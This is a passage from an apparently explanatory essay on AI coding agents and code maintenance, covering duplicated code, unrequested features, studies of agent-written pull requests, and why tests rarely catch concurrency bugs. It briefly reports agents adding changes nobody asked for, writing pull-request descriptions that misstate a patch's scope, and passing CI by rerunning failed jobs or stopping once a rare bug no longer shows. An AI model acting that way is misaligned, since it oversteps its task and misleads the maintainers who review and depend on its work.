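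### When a copy is reasonable

Some researchers have long argued that copying code can be good engineering. Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, examined clones in the Apache web server and the spreadsheet program Gnumeric. They judged that as many as 71% of the clones in one sample could make the software easier to maintain. For example, a developer can copy part of a program to try out a new feature without risking the version that people already use.

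Two pieces of code may also match only by coincidence. If the shop allows at most 99 mugs in an order and at most 99 addresses in an account, one shared function could check both limits. But if the shop raised one limit, that function would need an extra option, and two separate functions would have been simpler.

This defence fits copies that somebody made after weighing the alternatives. It is much weaker for a function like `_clean`, which exists because the agent never found the original. A maintainer can separate the two cases by asking whether a future change to one copy should also apply to the other, as it should for discount codes.

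### Whether agents make cleaning up cheap

Duplication would matter less if agents could easily remove it later, and there is some evidence that they can. GitHub's duplicate detector, an agent that examines recent changes, led to 96 proposed pull requests, and maintainers merged 76 of them. Elastic's *Code Duplication Fixer* opens a pull request that combines duplicates found by a companion tool. Neither company reports what the clean-up cost or whether total duplication fell, and new duplicates may appear faster than agents remove old ones.

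Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, assigned one of his 16 agents to merge duplicate code, because code from language models "frequently re-implements existing functionality". The team produced a working 100,000-line compiler, but Carlini did not measure how much the agent merging duplicates contributed.

In a controlled experiment for *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) asked an agent to improve 24,620 short programs, once on its own judgement and once with reports from a code-quality tool. They counted a result as effective if the program still passed its tests, which the agent could not see, and the tool gave it a higher score. With the reports, the share of effective results was 21 to 26 percentage points higher, but the agent used about three to five times as many tokens. Each program was a single file, so the experiment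 did not test the harder task of finding duplicate code elsewhere in a large repository. The researchers also used a fairly small open model, and stronger ones may do better.

Agents seem to remove little duplication unprompted. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) classified the reasons for 3,461 commits in which agents restructured Java code, most of them by OpenAI's Codex. Removing duplication was the main reason for 1.1%, compared with 13.7% in an earlier study of human developers. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) reported that agents performed poorly when asked to combine separate programs into a shared library, though that result is now old.

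Duplicate functions are also easier to combine before one of them changes. When the shop merged its "buy again" page, an agent could have replaced `quantity_ok` with `valid_quantity` without changing what either page did. After the fix, the functions differ, and whoever combines them has to find out whether the difference is deliberate. On the "buy again" page it is an oversight. But if the second function had served a returns page, where −3 means three mugs coming back, combining the two would stop customers from returning anything, and the existing tests would still pass.

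## Changes nobody asked for and features that must be maintained

The `_clean` function duplicates something the project already has. An agent can also add a feature that the project has never had and may not want, such as the shop's `dry_run` option, which checks a discount code without using it up. Nobody asked for this option, but it works, so no test of the shop's behaviour fails because of it.

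### Refactors, features and special cases

An agent that fixes the right bug may also refactor other code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Suppose the shop's developer asks for a fix to `redeem`, and the agent also renames the table `uses` in nine files. The shop works as before, but the reviewer has to read all nine files to find the few lines that fix the bug, and anyone with unfinished work in those files has to adapt it to the new name. If the fix is wrong, reverting the pull request also undoes the renaming. The maintainer can avoid most of this by asking for two pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* advises maintainers to give agents narrow tasks from the start, because projects merge larger changes less often.

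A pull request's description does not always reveal the extra work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions sometimes understate the scope of a change or mention changes that the patch does not contain. Serious mismatches were rare, at 1.7% of pull requests, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge.

Splitting the pull request does not help if a feature works but the project does not want it. Suppose a contributor's agent adds a feature that lets customers combine discount codes in one order. The shop may refuse it even if the code is flawless, because two half-price codes would make an order free or because the staff do not want to explain the rules.

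A special case is harder to recognise as a problem, because somebody did ask for it and the patch does what they asked. Suppose the shop wants some codes to work only for students and others only at weekends. Two agents, working from separate requests, add these lines to a version of `redeem` that also receives the customer:

```python
    if key.startswith("STUDENT") and not customer.is_student:
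        return False
    if key.startswith("WEEKEND") and not is_weekend():
        return False
```

Both rules pass their tests. Then the shop gives the code STUDENTUNION to everyone at a local concert, and most of the concertgoers cannot use it. A general design would store each code's conditions in a table, and `redeem` would check them. Every new special case makes that design harder to introduce, because it has to reproduce all the existing rules, and someone must first work out which of their effects were unintended.

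Telling an AI to change as little as possible would discourage unrequested refactors, but it would also encourage special cases, since adding two lines is a smaller change than adding a new table. The size of a patch is therefore not a reliable measure of whether its scope is right.

### Why the tests still pass

A test for `dry_run` might call `redeem("SPRING10", dry_run=True)` and check that the number of recorded uses stays the same. This can show that the option works, but not that the shop should have it. The older tests call `redeem` without the option, which is off by default, so they pass as before. A developer could write a test that fails if `redeem` accepts a second argument, but only after thinking of that addition, and nobody can list every feature that a project does not want. (Projects can automate some limits on scope, such as which files a patch may change.)

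Once the project has merged the `dry_run` option, the option's tests make it slightly harder to remove. A maintainer who deletes it will see those tests fail, and then has to decide whether people use the option.

Tests catch an unrequested change if it breaks something they cover. *Adversarial Review* (2026), which describes a method where AI agents criticise each other's work, gives an example from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The issue asked for a `header_rows` option when writing tables in a certain format. An agent working alone wrote a 24-line patch that passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. With other agents involved, the patch grew to 32 lines, removed an existing class variable and added a method for reading tables, because a reviewing agent had asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The paper classes these additions as scope creep, and the larger patch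 failed the tests. If the extra code had worked, the tests would have accepted both patches. The example suggests that adding an AI reviewer can widen a change as well as correct it.

### What a merged feature costs later

Releasing `dry_run` implicitly commits a project to keeping it. Other programs may start to use the option, and the maintainers usually cannot see which ones, so they could break those programs by removing or renaming it. They also have to document what its result means. If `redeem` returns `True` with the option on, the code had a use left at that moment, but another customer may take that use before the first one pays.

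Features also interact. Each new on/off option doubles the number of possible combinations of settings, so going from ten options to eleven raises it from 1,024 to 2,048. Most combinations are harmless, but the eleventh option creates ten new pairs that could conflict. For example, if the shop had both `dry_run` and combined codes, checking two codes one at a time could approve both, even if the shop didn't allow them to be used together.

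The person who contributes a feature often doesn't have to maintain it. A post on the forum of the software company Modular, *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, points out that outside contributors are responsible for a feature until the project merges it, and are then "off the hook". It adds that some people could use agents to climb a project's contributor rankings by submitting many small pull requests of little value.

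Maintainers cannot walk away so easily. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a post by the maintainer of several widely used libraries, describes pull requests that have waited for years. While writing it, the maintainer came across a report of a security vulnerability in one of the libraries, Afero, that had been open since June 2025, hidden by the backlog. Unwanted pull requests lengthen queues like this one, even if the project eventually rejects them all.

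Those queues are growing. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub as reporting that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. The paper also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing developers' work. Median time in review was 441.5% higher when organisations used AI most than when they used it least, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. Other changes in those organisations may explain part of these increases.

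Computing capacity can also become a bottleneck. Lamb reports that on some days in the autumn of 2026, CI jobs for the DataFusion query engine waited more than seven hours to start. The project now runs contributors' tests in their own copies of the repository, where the jobs use a separate allowance of computing time.

### Shorter patches and a general design in DataFusion

Reviewers in DataFusion also made pull requests smaller after the code already worked. One pull request added 1,526 lines, including long comments that made the code harder to follow. Lamb asked the author to read those comments and explain them in their own words. After a few rounds, the patch added 1,164 lines, 24% fewer. Another pull request changed more than 1,200 lines of code and tests, and Lamb found the change in behaviour hard to verify. The merged version changed 191 lines and showed the new behaviour clearly.

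In both cases the project wanted the change but not everything that came with it. Lamb picked these examples to show that asking for revisions is worthwhile. Both patches needed several, but he does not report how long the reviews took. He has more pull requests than he can review, and according to his earlier post, this has slowed larger projects such as choosing a better order in which to combine tables.

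His third example is the series of special-case patches that the maintainers stopped in favour of a general design. The patches produced wrong results, which are worse than an error message because users may not notice them. Each patch handled a new kind of subquery, a query inside another query. For example, a shop might want to list every order larger than the customer's average order. The inner query calculates that average, so it depends on which customer's order the outer query is examining. Running the inner query again for every order would be slow, so query engines try to rewrite the whole query as a join, which matches rows from two tables.

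In a comment on an earlier DataFusion pull request, the contributor irenjj outlined one general method. It turns subqueries into a common intermediate form called a dependent join, removes the dependence, and then removes duplicated work. This takes far more effort than writing a special case, and someone who only needs one failing query to work has little reason to attempt it.

Even correct code can need this kind of work. Another contributor, kosiew, filed an issue about a part of DataFusion's subquery code that was "functionally correct today". The code kept related information in several loosely connected data structures, which made future changes harder to reason about. kosiew proposed putting the information in one place without changing the behaviour. Maintainers would have no reason to look for this problem if they saw only that the tests passed.

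### How often maintainers reject unwanted changes

Examples from one project do not show how common unwanted changes are. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "slop", a dismissive term for low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories. Of these, 94.1% added more lines than they deleted. Maintainers, submitters or bots closed 97.9% without merging them, typically within about six hours.

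Neither percentage is very informative on its own. Maintainers mostly flag pull requests they are about to reject, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them were closed. Ordinary features and fixes probably also add more lines than they delete, and the researchers give no comparable figure for unflagged pull requests. The median flagged pull request added only 33 lines, so much of the burden probably comes from the number of pull requests rather than their size.

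The reasons that maintainers gave are more informative. One pull request can have several, and the table shows those most relevant to unwanted work:

| Reason | All projects | Without the two largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Duplicate pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Speculative change | 46 | 35 |
| Unsuitable size | 37 | 33 |
| No reason stated | 439 | 100 |

A change counts as pointless if the maintainer saw no value in it. It counts as speculative if it fixed a fault that never occurs in practice or added a feature nobody had discussed. "Unsuitable size" includes changes that were too small as well as too large.

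Two projects, Hugging Face's transformers (a machine-learning library) and click (a Python library for building command-line programs), account for about 42% of the sample and 339 of the 439 cases without a stated reason. Pull requests closed as pointless or speculative make up less than 8% of the sample, even if none was both. The true share could be much higher, because so many closures have no explanation. About two thirds of the flagged pull requests were linked to an issue, so a request for a change does not show that the change was welcome.

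*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* examined 600 rejected pull requests from agents, whether or not maintainers called them "slop", and identified the main reason for each rejection. Only 24 (4%) were rejected as unwanted features, a category that includes excessive changes, such as a pull request whose reviewer wanted smaller ones. Another 142 duplicated other pull requests, 228 were closed without meaningful human attention, and 38 were no longer accessible. Without the last two groups, unwanted features made up 24 of the remaining 334 rejections, or about 7%.

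Two studies of rejected bug fixes also found few cases where the work was unwanted. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 fixes and found three that maintainers had closed as low priority. It found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Fixes that were no longer relevant still drew a median of three comments before someone closed them. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 326 fixes and found that another pull request had already resolved the issue in 72 cases. It classed 26 as low priority or obsolete, although its breakdown by agent adds up to only 16.

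Maintainers are less likely to find a bug fix unwanted than a new feature, so these two studies provide little evidence about features. They also draw on the same collection of pull requests as the study of 600, so the three results are not independent. Still, none of this research supports the idea that unwanted features are a leading reason for rejecting agents' work. Duplicates and lack of attention are much more common reasons.

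### Complexity after a project adopts agents

Studies of rejected pull requests leave out the unwanted additions that projects merged. To estimate how AI tools affect the code itself, researchers have compared whole projects before and after they adopted the tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* followed 806 projects that had added a configuration file for the AI code editor Cursor and 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing the change in each adopting project with the change in similar projects over the same months.

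Three of the same researchers, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, then used the method to study agents that open their own pull requests. They separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor. The table gives the average changes after adoption, with brackets around those that are not statistically significant:

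| Monthly measure | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | (−6.3%) |
| Commits | (+2.6%) | +36.3% | (+3.1%) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Warnings from code-checking tools | +30.3% | +17.7% | (+19.0%) |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7.0%) | (+7.9%) | (−0.9%) |

Complexity is a score for the whole codebase that rises with branches and loops, especially nested ones. It increased in all three groups, while the gains in output varied. The gains with Cursor lasted about two months. The projects that already had an AI editor became more complex after adopting agents, with no clear gain in speed.

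The Cursor study also estimates how much complexity slows later work. In its statistical model, multiplying complexity by *k* multiplies the number of lines added in the next month by *k*^(−0.718). Doubling complexity would therefore reduce the lines added by 1 − 2^(−0.718), or about 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, apparently because it uses 2^0.718, which is 1.645.) By the same formula, the observed 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce them by about 22%. The researchers do not think complexity alone explains why the early gains disappeared, and suggest that some developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

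These studies cannot distinguish wanted code from unwanted code, and extra complexity may be justified when it comes with features that people need. Much, but not all, of the rise in complexity in the Cursor projects came with growth in the codebase. In the follow-up, complexity in some projects was already rising faster than in the comparison group before they adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase. Most of those projects adopted agents in spring or summer 2025, and the Cursor projects adopted Cursor earlier, so neither result describes the tools of late 2026.

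Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, suggest that people do some of the later work. When the share of a project's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. Among commits by people, the odds were almost 9% higher. These are associations, and they do not show how long the corrections took.

### The need behind an unwanted patch

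A maintainer who closes unwanted pull requests without considering why someone opened them may lose useful information. De Icaza argues that each pull request to his terminal library, SwiftTerm, reveals a real user's problem, even if the code needs more work. Before people started sending him AI-assisted pull requests, he looked through their copies of the repository to see what they were struggling with. The AI-written fixes he found there were often fundamentally wrong. He then fixed the bug or built the feature himself.

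Even the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop offer some support for this. In a sample of 1,786, Raskin and colleagues found 12 that maintainers had closed because a new pull request included some or all of the same changes, and another 11 that projects had merged outright. These cases are few, but they show that a maintainer can dislike a pull request and still find something useful in it.

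De Icaza's argument is weaker when no user had a problem. The contributor who opened 12 DataFusion pull requests in under three hours probably had not run into 12 problems while using the software. Lamb thinks most such contributors mean well, and that some may tell an agent to "find and fix bugs in open source projects". A patch for a fault that can never occur does not show that a user needed a change either.

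Lamb gives priority to pull requests from people who use the software, because they can judge which changes would help. De Icaza's reasoning is similar, but Lamb no longer assumes that each patch comes from a user. He complains that in many new pull requests, contributors describe the code in detail but say little about the problem it solves. Knowing the problem can matter more than having the patch. The contributor who wanted to combine discount codes, for example, may have had two codes and no easy way to tell which one saved more. The shop could apply the better code automatically and still allow only one per order.

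## Why tests rarely expose concurrency errors

The double discount in `redeem` is harder to spot than the special cases and spare options in the shop's code, because each line looks right on its own. The agent's tests cannot expose it because their calls never overlap. A test with overlapping calls could expose it, but would usually pass.

### Threads, locks and the ways they go wrong

A program's threads share its memory, so one thread can read a value that another is about to change. The operating system's scheduler controls when each thread runs and when it is paused so that another can run. Programmers normally have little control over this timing, so their code has to work whatever the scheduler does.

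The usual protection is a lock. A thread takes the lock before it uses shared data and releases it afterwards, and any other thread that asks for the same lock has to wait. This version of `redeem` (without the `dry_run` option) gives out only one discount if a code has one use left:

```python
def redeem(code):
    key = _clean(code)
    with lock:
        if uses[key] >= limit[key]:
            return False
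        uses[key] += 1
        return True
```

The lock works only if every function that changes `uses` also acquires it, and only within one running copy of the program. If the shop runs its web server on two machines, each has its own lock, so the shop needs to do the check in a database that both machines share.

The agent's version has no lock, so one thread can read `uses` while another writes to it. This is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronization and at least one of them writes. The double discount is an atomicity violation, in which another thread runs between steps that must happen together.

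Fixing the data race doesn't necessarily fix the atomicity violation. Suppose a developer takes the lock for the comparison, releases it, and takes it again for the addition. Two threads can no longer access `uses` at the same time, but both can still pass the comparison before either adds 1.

Locks can also cause deadlocks. Suppose the shop lets customers move money between gift cards, and locks both cards during each transfer. One thread moves money from card 1 to card 2 and locks card 1 first, while another moves money the other way and locks card 2 first. Each thread then waits forever for the card that the other has locked. The shop can prevent this by always locking the card with the lower number first.

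*Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) describes another common error, the order violation, in which one thread relies on something that another has not yet done. In the Mozilla browser, for example, one thread created a second thread and then stored a reference to it. The second thread sometimes started so quickly that it used the reference before the first had stored it, and the browser crashed. A lock around each access would not have prevented this, because a lock stops two threads from acting at once but does not control which goes first.

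### Counting the possible orders

Even a single line of code can involve several steps. To run `uses[key] += 1`, a thread reads the old count, adds 1 and writes the result. If two threads run this line at the same time without a lock, the shop can lose one of the updates:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Recorded uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | adds 1 to get 1 | | 0 |
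| 4 | | adds 1 to get 1 | 0 |
| 5 | writes 1 | | 1 |
| 6 | | writes 1 | 1 |

Two customers have used the code, but the shop has recorded only one use. If the code were limited to one use, the records would look correct even though the shop had given an extra discount.

For *n* threads of *k* steps each, the number of possible orders is

(*nk*)! / (*k*!)ⁿ

If *n* threads each take *k* steps, all *nk* steps can be arranged in (*nk*)! ways. But each thread's own steps always happen in the same sequence, so we divide by *k*! once for each thread. For the counter, with two threads of three steps each, this gives 6! / (3! × 3!) = 720 / 36 = 20 orders. The final count is right only if one thread finishes all three steps before the other starts, because the second thread must read the value the first one wrote. Only two orders satisfy this, A before B and B before A, so the other 18 lose an update.

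The number of orders grows very quickly:

| Threads | Steps in each thread | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 |
| 3 | 10 | about 5.6 trillion |
| 2 | 100 | about 9 × 10⁵⁸ |

The formula assumes that no locks restrict the order and that the program takes one step at a time. Locks reduce the number of orders, but compilers and processors sometimes rearrange memory accesses in unsynchronized code, which can produce results that none of these orders would give. Complete testing would also have to cover every order for every input, which Lu and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

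### Why the harmful orders seldom occur in a test

The scheduler does not choose evenly among the 20 orders. If it did, the counter would lose an update in nine runs out of ten, and almost any test with two threads would soon expose the bug. So the share of orders that lose an update is not the probability of losing one, and it even depends on how we count the steps. If we leave out the addition, which does not touch shared memory, there are only 6 orders, and 4 of them lose an update.

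A thread usually runs many steps before the scheduler pauses it. Suppose a single processor runs each thread for 5 milliseconds at a time, and a thread takes 50 nanoseconds between reading the count and writing it. If the pause is equally likely to come at any moment, it falls between the read and the write once in 100,000 times. Even then, an error occurs only if another thread updates the same discount code before the first one resumes.

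Two threads can run at the same time on a machine with several processors, which makes an overlap more likely. But starting a thread takes time, so in a short test the first thread may finish before the second begins. A test's author can improve the odds of an overlap by making all the threads wait for a common signal and repeating the test many times. A pause between the comparison and the addition in `redeem` would expose the double discount almost every time, but only someone who already suspected those lines would think to add it.

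Developers of large programs also have difficulty reproducing concurrency errors. Lu and colleagues quote a Mozilla developer who worked on the browser all day and saw a particular bug "only once a day". In another case, programmers closed a bug report because they could not reproduce the bug. They fixed it only after somebody found a reliable way to trigger it.

A busy server is more likely to trigger concurrency bugs than a quiet test machine, because more threads compete for the processors and the scheduler switches between them more often. Delays can also greatly lengthen the period in which a bug can occur. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an example from October 2025, which involved separate programs rather than threads. Several copies of an automated program kept the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. Before applying a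 new set of addresses, each copy checked once that its set was newer than the last one applied.

One copy passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays while another copy applied a much newer set of addresses. The delayed copy then overwrote the newer addresses with its old ones because, like the agent's `redeem`, it relied on a check that was out of date. The other copy's clean-up process deleted the old set, which left the service's main regional address empty. Customers in the region could not open new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

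### The arithmetic of a rare failure

Suppose a bug appears once in 100,000 runs, independently each time. The probability that *N* runs all pass is (1 − 1/100,000)ᴺ:

| Runs | Expected failures | Probability that every run passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

If a concurrency error occurs in about one of every 100,000 runs, 1,000 CI runs of a test that can expose it still have a 99% chance of all passing. If customers use the code a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. A project would need about 300,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

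A test can pass many times in a row and still miss a rare concurrency error. If an error appeared in 3 of every 1,000 runs, 1,000 runs would all pass about 5% of the time. A thousand straight passes are therefore good evidence against failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, but not against lower ones. At a million uses a day, a rate just below 3 in 1,000 would mean almost 3,000 failures a day.

These calculations assume that the bug is equally likely in CI and in production. If CI always runs the test on similar, lightly loaded machines, the order of operations that triggers the bug may be much rarer there, or may never occur. In that case, even 300,000 passes would be little evidence that the code works on a busy server.

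### Reruns that hide a real fault

When a concurrency bug does make a test fail, the test will probably pass when rerun. Developers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. Many flaky failures have harmless causes, such as a slow network or a test that depends on the time of day, so CI systems often rerun failed tests automatically.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, reruns a failed test up to five times. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single pass is enough to label the test flaky and stop it from blocking the build. A test therefore blocks the build only if it fails six times in a row. If a real bug made the test fail half the time, the chance of blocking the build would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. If the bug made the test fail one time in ten,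 the chance would be one in a million.

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) describes similar policies. Developers at Google could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. A tool also stopped the flakiest tests from blocking changes and filed a bug for the developers. Micco acknowledges that this "could easily mask a real race condition". Almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree, and developers commonly ignored real failures in them because false alarms were so frequent.

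Rerunning tests is a practical way to deal with flakiness. Each of the 10,000 Chromium builds that Haben and colleagues examined had at least one flaky test, and the average was well over a hundred, too many to investigate before each merge. But ignoring every test with a history of flakiness would miss many consistent failures. In 2,415 of the builds, at least one test failed on every attempt, and in 1,766 of these (73%), every such test had been flaky in other builds.

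Haben and colleagues also used machine learning to predict which tests were flaky. When the predictor labelled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it also mislabelled 76.2% of the failures that revealed real faults. About 99% of the failures in the evaluation were flaky, so labelling every failure flaky would have been about as precise. The researchers counted a failure as a real fault only if it recurred on every rerun, so a failure caused by a real concurrency bug would count as flaky if the test passed on a second attempt. The study therefore cannot show how many such bugs were missed.

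Some flaky tests have probably found real concurrency bugs, since concurrency is a common cause of flakiness. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, examined 559 reports of flaky tests that developers had fixed in SAP HANA, a large commercial database. Concurrency was the most common cause, at 23% of all reports and 39% of those about unit tests. These figures include timing mistakes in the tests as well as faults in the database, so they do not show how often a flaky test had found a real bug.

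If a test fails intermittently because of a fault in the database, rerunning it until it passes leaves the bug for users to find. Google warns that if the cause lies in the production code, "ignoring the test means ignoring a production bug". *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) interviewed developers about flaky tests. One participant described intermittent failures, caused by memory problems, that the team learned of when they appeared at a customer's site.

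Agents may add to the false alarms. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agent-written tests were more prone to flakiness than human-written ones, mainly because they used random values and files carelessly. Failing to wait properly for another task to finish, which is closer to a concurrency problem, was slightly less common in agents' tests (1.4%) than in people's (1.9%). But more false alarms of any kind make it easier to dismiss a failure caused by a real race. An agent whose only goal is to pass CI may also succeed by rerunning the failed job without changing the code.

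When a test fails, a project can save the logs of the failed run, then rerun the test a few hundred times on the code from before and after the change. A higher failure rate after the change suggests that the change introduced a bug or made an existing one easier to trigger. Micco mentions a tool at Google that looks for such increases and tries to identify the change responsible.

### A thread-safe map used unsafely

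A program can have a concurrency error even if it uses only data structures designed for several threads. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, a benchmark of concurrent programs written by language models, print a Java program that tracks vehicles. It stores each vehicle's location in a `ConcurrentHashMap`, a table that several threads can use safely at once. With shorter names, the method that updates a location is:

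```java
boolean setLocation(String id, String place) {
    if (!locations.containsKey(id)) return false;
    locations.put(id, place);
    return true;
}
```

The method first checks that the vehicle exists and then stores its new location. Each call to the map is atomic, meaning no other thread can see it half done. The two calls together are not atomic, but this is harmless in the program as printed because nothing removes a vehicle, so one that exists at the check still exists at the update. Huang and colleagues instead criticise the program for never starting a second thread.

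The rest of this example is invented and does not come from the paper. Suppose the tracker goes into a real product that uses several threads. A year later, someone asks an agent for a way to delete vehicles that the company has sold, and the agent opens a pull request with one new method:

```java
boolean remove(String id) {
    return locations.remove(id) != null;
}
```

The method returns `true` if it deleted a vehicle. The agent's tests delete a vehicle, check that it has gone, and check that `setLocation` now returns `false` for it. They all pass, and every line of both methods runs. But suppose van 7 reports its location just as somebody deletes it:

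| Step | Thread A updates van 7 | Thread B deletes van 7 | Is van 7 in the map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `containsKey` returns `true` | | yes |
| 2 | | `remove` deletes the van and returns `true` | no |
| 3 | `put` stores the new location | | yes |

Van 7 is back on the map and stays there until somebody deletes it again. Both methods returned `true`, so neither caller is alerted to the error. This could not happen if one method had finished before the other started. If the update came first, the deletion would remove the van, and if the deletion came first, the update would return `false`.

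Thread A makes two calls to the map and thread B makes one, so the calls can run in three orders, and only the one in the table is harmful. The map synchronizes every access, so the program has no data race. A race detector, which looks for data races while a program runs, would report nothing.

A reviewer could easily miss the error too. The pull request shows one correct new method, but the lines that now cause trouble are in an old method that the patch does not change. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to know that `setLocation` relies on vehicles never disappearing, an assumption that may not be written down anywhere.

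Java already has an atomic operation for this purpose. Doug Lea, who wrote the documentation for Java's `ConcurrentMap`, describes `replace(key, value)` as equivalent to `containsKey` followed by `put`, "except that the action is performed atomically". It returns the old value, or `null` if the key was missing. (`ConcurrentHashMap` does not allow `null` as a value, so the result is unambiguous.) The update method becomes:

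```java
boolean setLocation(String id, String place) {
    return locations.replace(id, place) != null;
}
```

Each thread now makes a single call, so the calls can run in only two orders. If `replace` runs first, thread B then deletes the van. If the deletion runs first, `replace` does nothing and the method returns `false`.

People made this kind of mistake long before language models wrote code. In *Check-then-Act Misuse of Java Concurrent Collections*, Lin and Dig (2012) found 282 cases in 28 widely used open-source projects. They reported 155, of which developers examined 90 and confirmed 60 as new bugs.

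*Testing Atomicity of Composed Concurrent Operations* (Shacham, Bronson and colleagues, 2011) describes a bug in Tomcat, a widely used web server. In version 5, the method for removing an attribute held a lock while it checked for the attribute, read it and deleted it. In version 6, the developers switched to a `ConcurrentHashMap` and removed the lock. Two threads could then call the method for the same attribute, and both could return it as if each had deleted it. The developers probably thought the safer map made the lock unnecessary, and an agent asked to tidy up the code could easily make the same mistake.

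The researchers' tool found 56 such atomicity violations in real programs by running each method and deliberately adding operations that interfered with it. A random search of possible executions found none. The researchers had earlier spent about a week exposing a single Tomcat bug by running the whole program, and they had to write a special test and influence the scheduling to do it. Some of the 56 violations could not yet cause a failure, as was true of the tracker before the new pull request. Shacham and colleagues report that developers fixed these latent problems too, because they worried that later, apparently unrelated changes might trigger them.

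### How little most real bugs need

The steps of a concurrent program can run in an enormous number of orders, but most real concurrency bugs depend on the order of only a few steps. Lu and colleagues examined 105 bugs from four large open-source programs: the MySQL database, the Apache web server, Mozilla and the OpenOffice suite. For each bug, they worked out the smallest set of steps whose order would guarantee the failure.

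| Finding | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Needs at most two threads | 101 of 105 |
| Needs a particular order among at most four accesses to memory or locks | 97 of 105 |
| Is an atomicity or order violation (deadlocks excluded) | 72 of 74 |
| Involves only one variable (deadlocks excluded) | 49 of 74 |

The tracker bug, which involves two threads, three calls and one map, fits this pattern, and so does the double discount. Seven of the 31 deadlocks involved only one thread, which was waiting for a resource it already held. An ordinary test can expose that kind of deadlock because it doesn't take a second thread to cause it.

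The other 25 non-deadlock bugs involved several variables, which can make bugs harder to fix. The tracker needs only one call to `replace` because it keeps its data in one map. If it also kept each vehicle's driver in a second map, no single call could update both, and the developer would need a lock or a different design. Only 20 of the 74 fixes added or changed locks.

Some attempted fixes made the bugs harder to find. Lu and colleagues found 23 faulty patches that developers had written for the Mozilla bugs. Six made the original failure less frequent without removing it, five introduced a new concurrency bug, and the other 12 introduced bugs of other kinds. A patch that reduced failures from one run in 10 to one in 100,000 would make the test pass almost every time, so an agent that revises its code until the tests pass would stop without removing the bug.

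The study's figures may make concurrency bugs look simpler than they are. Lu and colleagues chose reports that clearly explained the cause and had a known fix, so they were less likely to include bugs that nobody could reproduce or understand. All four programs used C or C++, and they warn that operating systems and other kinds of software may differ.

Even so, the findings suggest that a tool could search far fewer orders. Two threads that each make 100 memory accesses can interleave in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways. There are about 65 million ways to choose four of the 200 accesses, and each choice has at most six possible orders. Checking all of these orders would still take a lot of work, but a computer could do it for a small program. The tool would also have to supply an input that reaches the chosen accesses and control the threads closely enough to force each order. An ordinary test can supply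 the input, but it leaves the order to the scheduler.

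## What race detectors and model checkers find in AI-written code

Specialised tools can catch many of the concurrency errors that ordinary tests miss, but each tool detects only certain kinds. Suppose an agent tries to fix the double discount with this version of `redeem`:

```python
def redeem(code):
    key = _clean(code)
    with lock:
        if uses[key] >= limit[key]:
            return False
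    with lock:
        uses[key] += 1
    return True
```

As before, taking the lock twice removes the data race but not the double discount.

### Race detectors

ThreadSanitizer is a race detector for languages including C, C++ and Go. According to *XRust* (2026), which adapts it to check Linux drivers, the compiler adds calls to the detector around memory accesses and synchronization operations. The detector uses these calls to work out which steps "happen before" others. Within a thread, earlier steps happen before later ones. When one thread releases a lock and another then takes it, everything the first did before the release happens before everything the second does afterwards. The detector reports a race if two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes, and no chain of these orderings connects the two accesses.

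A race detector can report a race even if the two accesses happen at different times. In a Go example on the programming blog Double Free Dev, one thread sleeps for ten seconds before it changes a counter, and the detector can still report the race because nothing forces the other thread to go first. If the shop had written the agent's original, unlocked `redeem` in Go, a test that called it from two threads would very probably produce a report, even if the shop never gave away a discount during the test. The shop would then not have to wait for the one run in 100,000 that fails.

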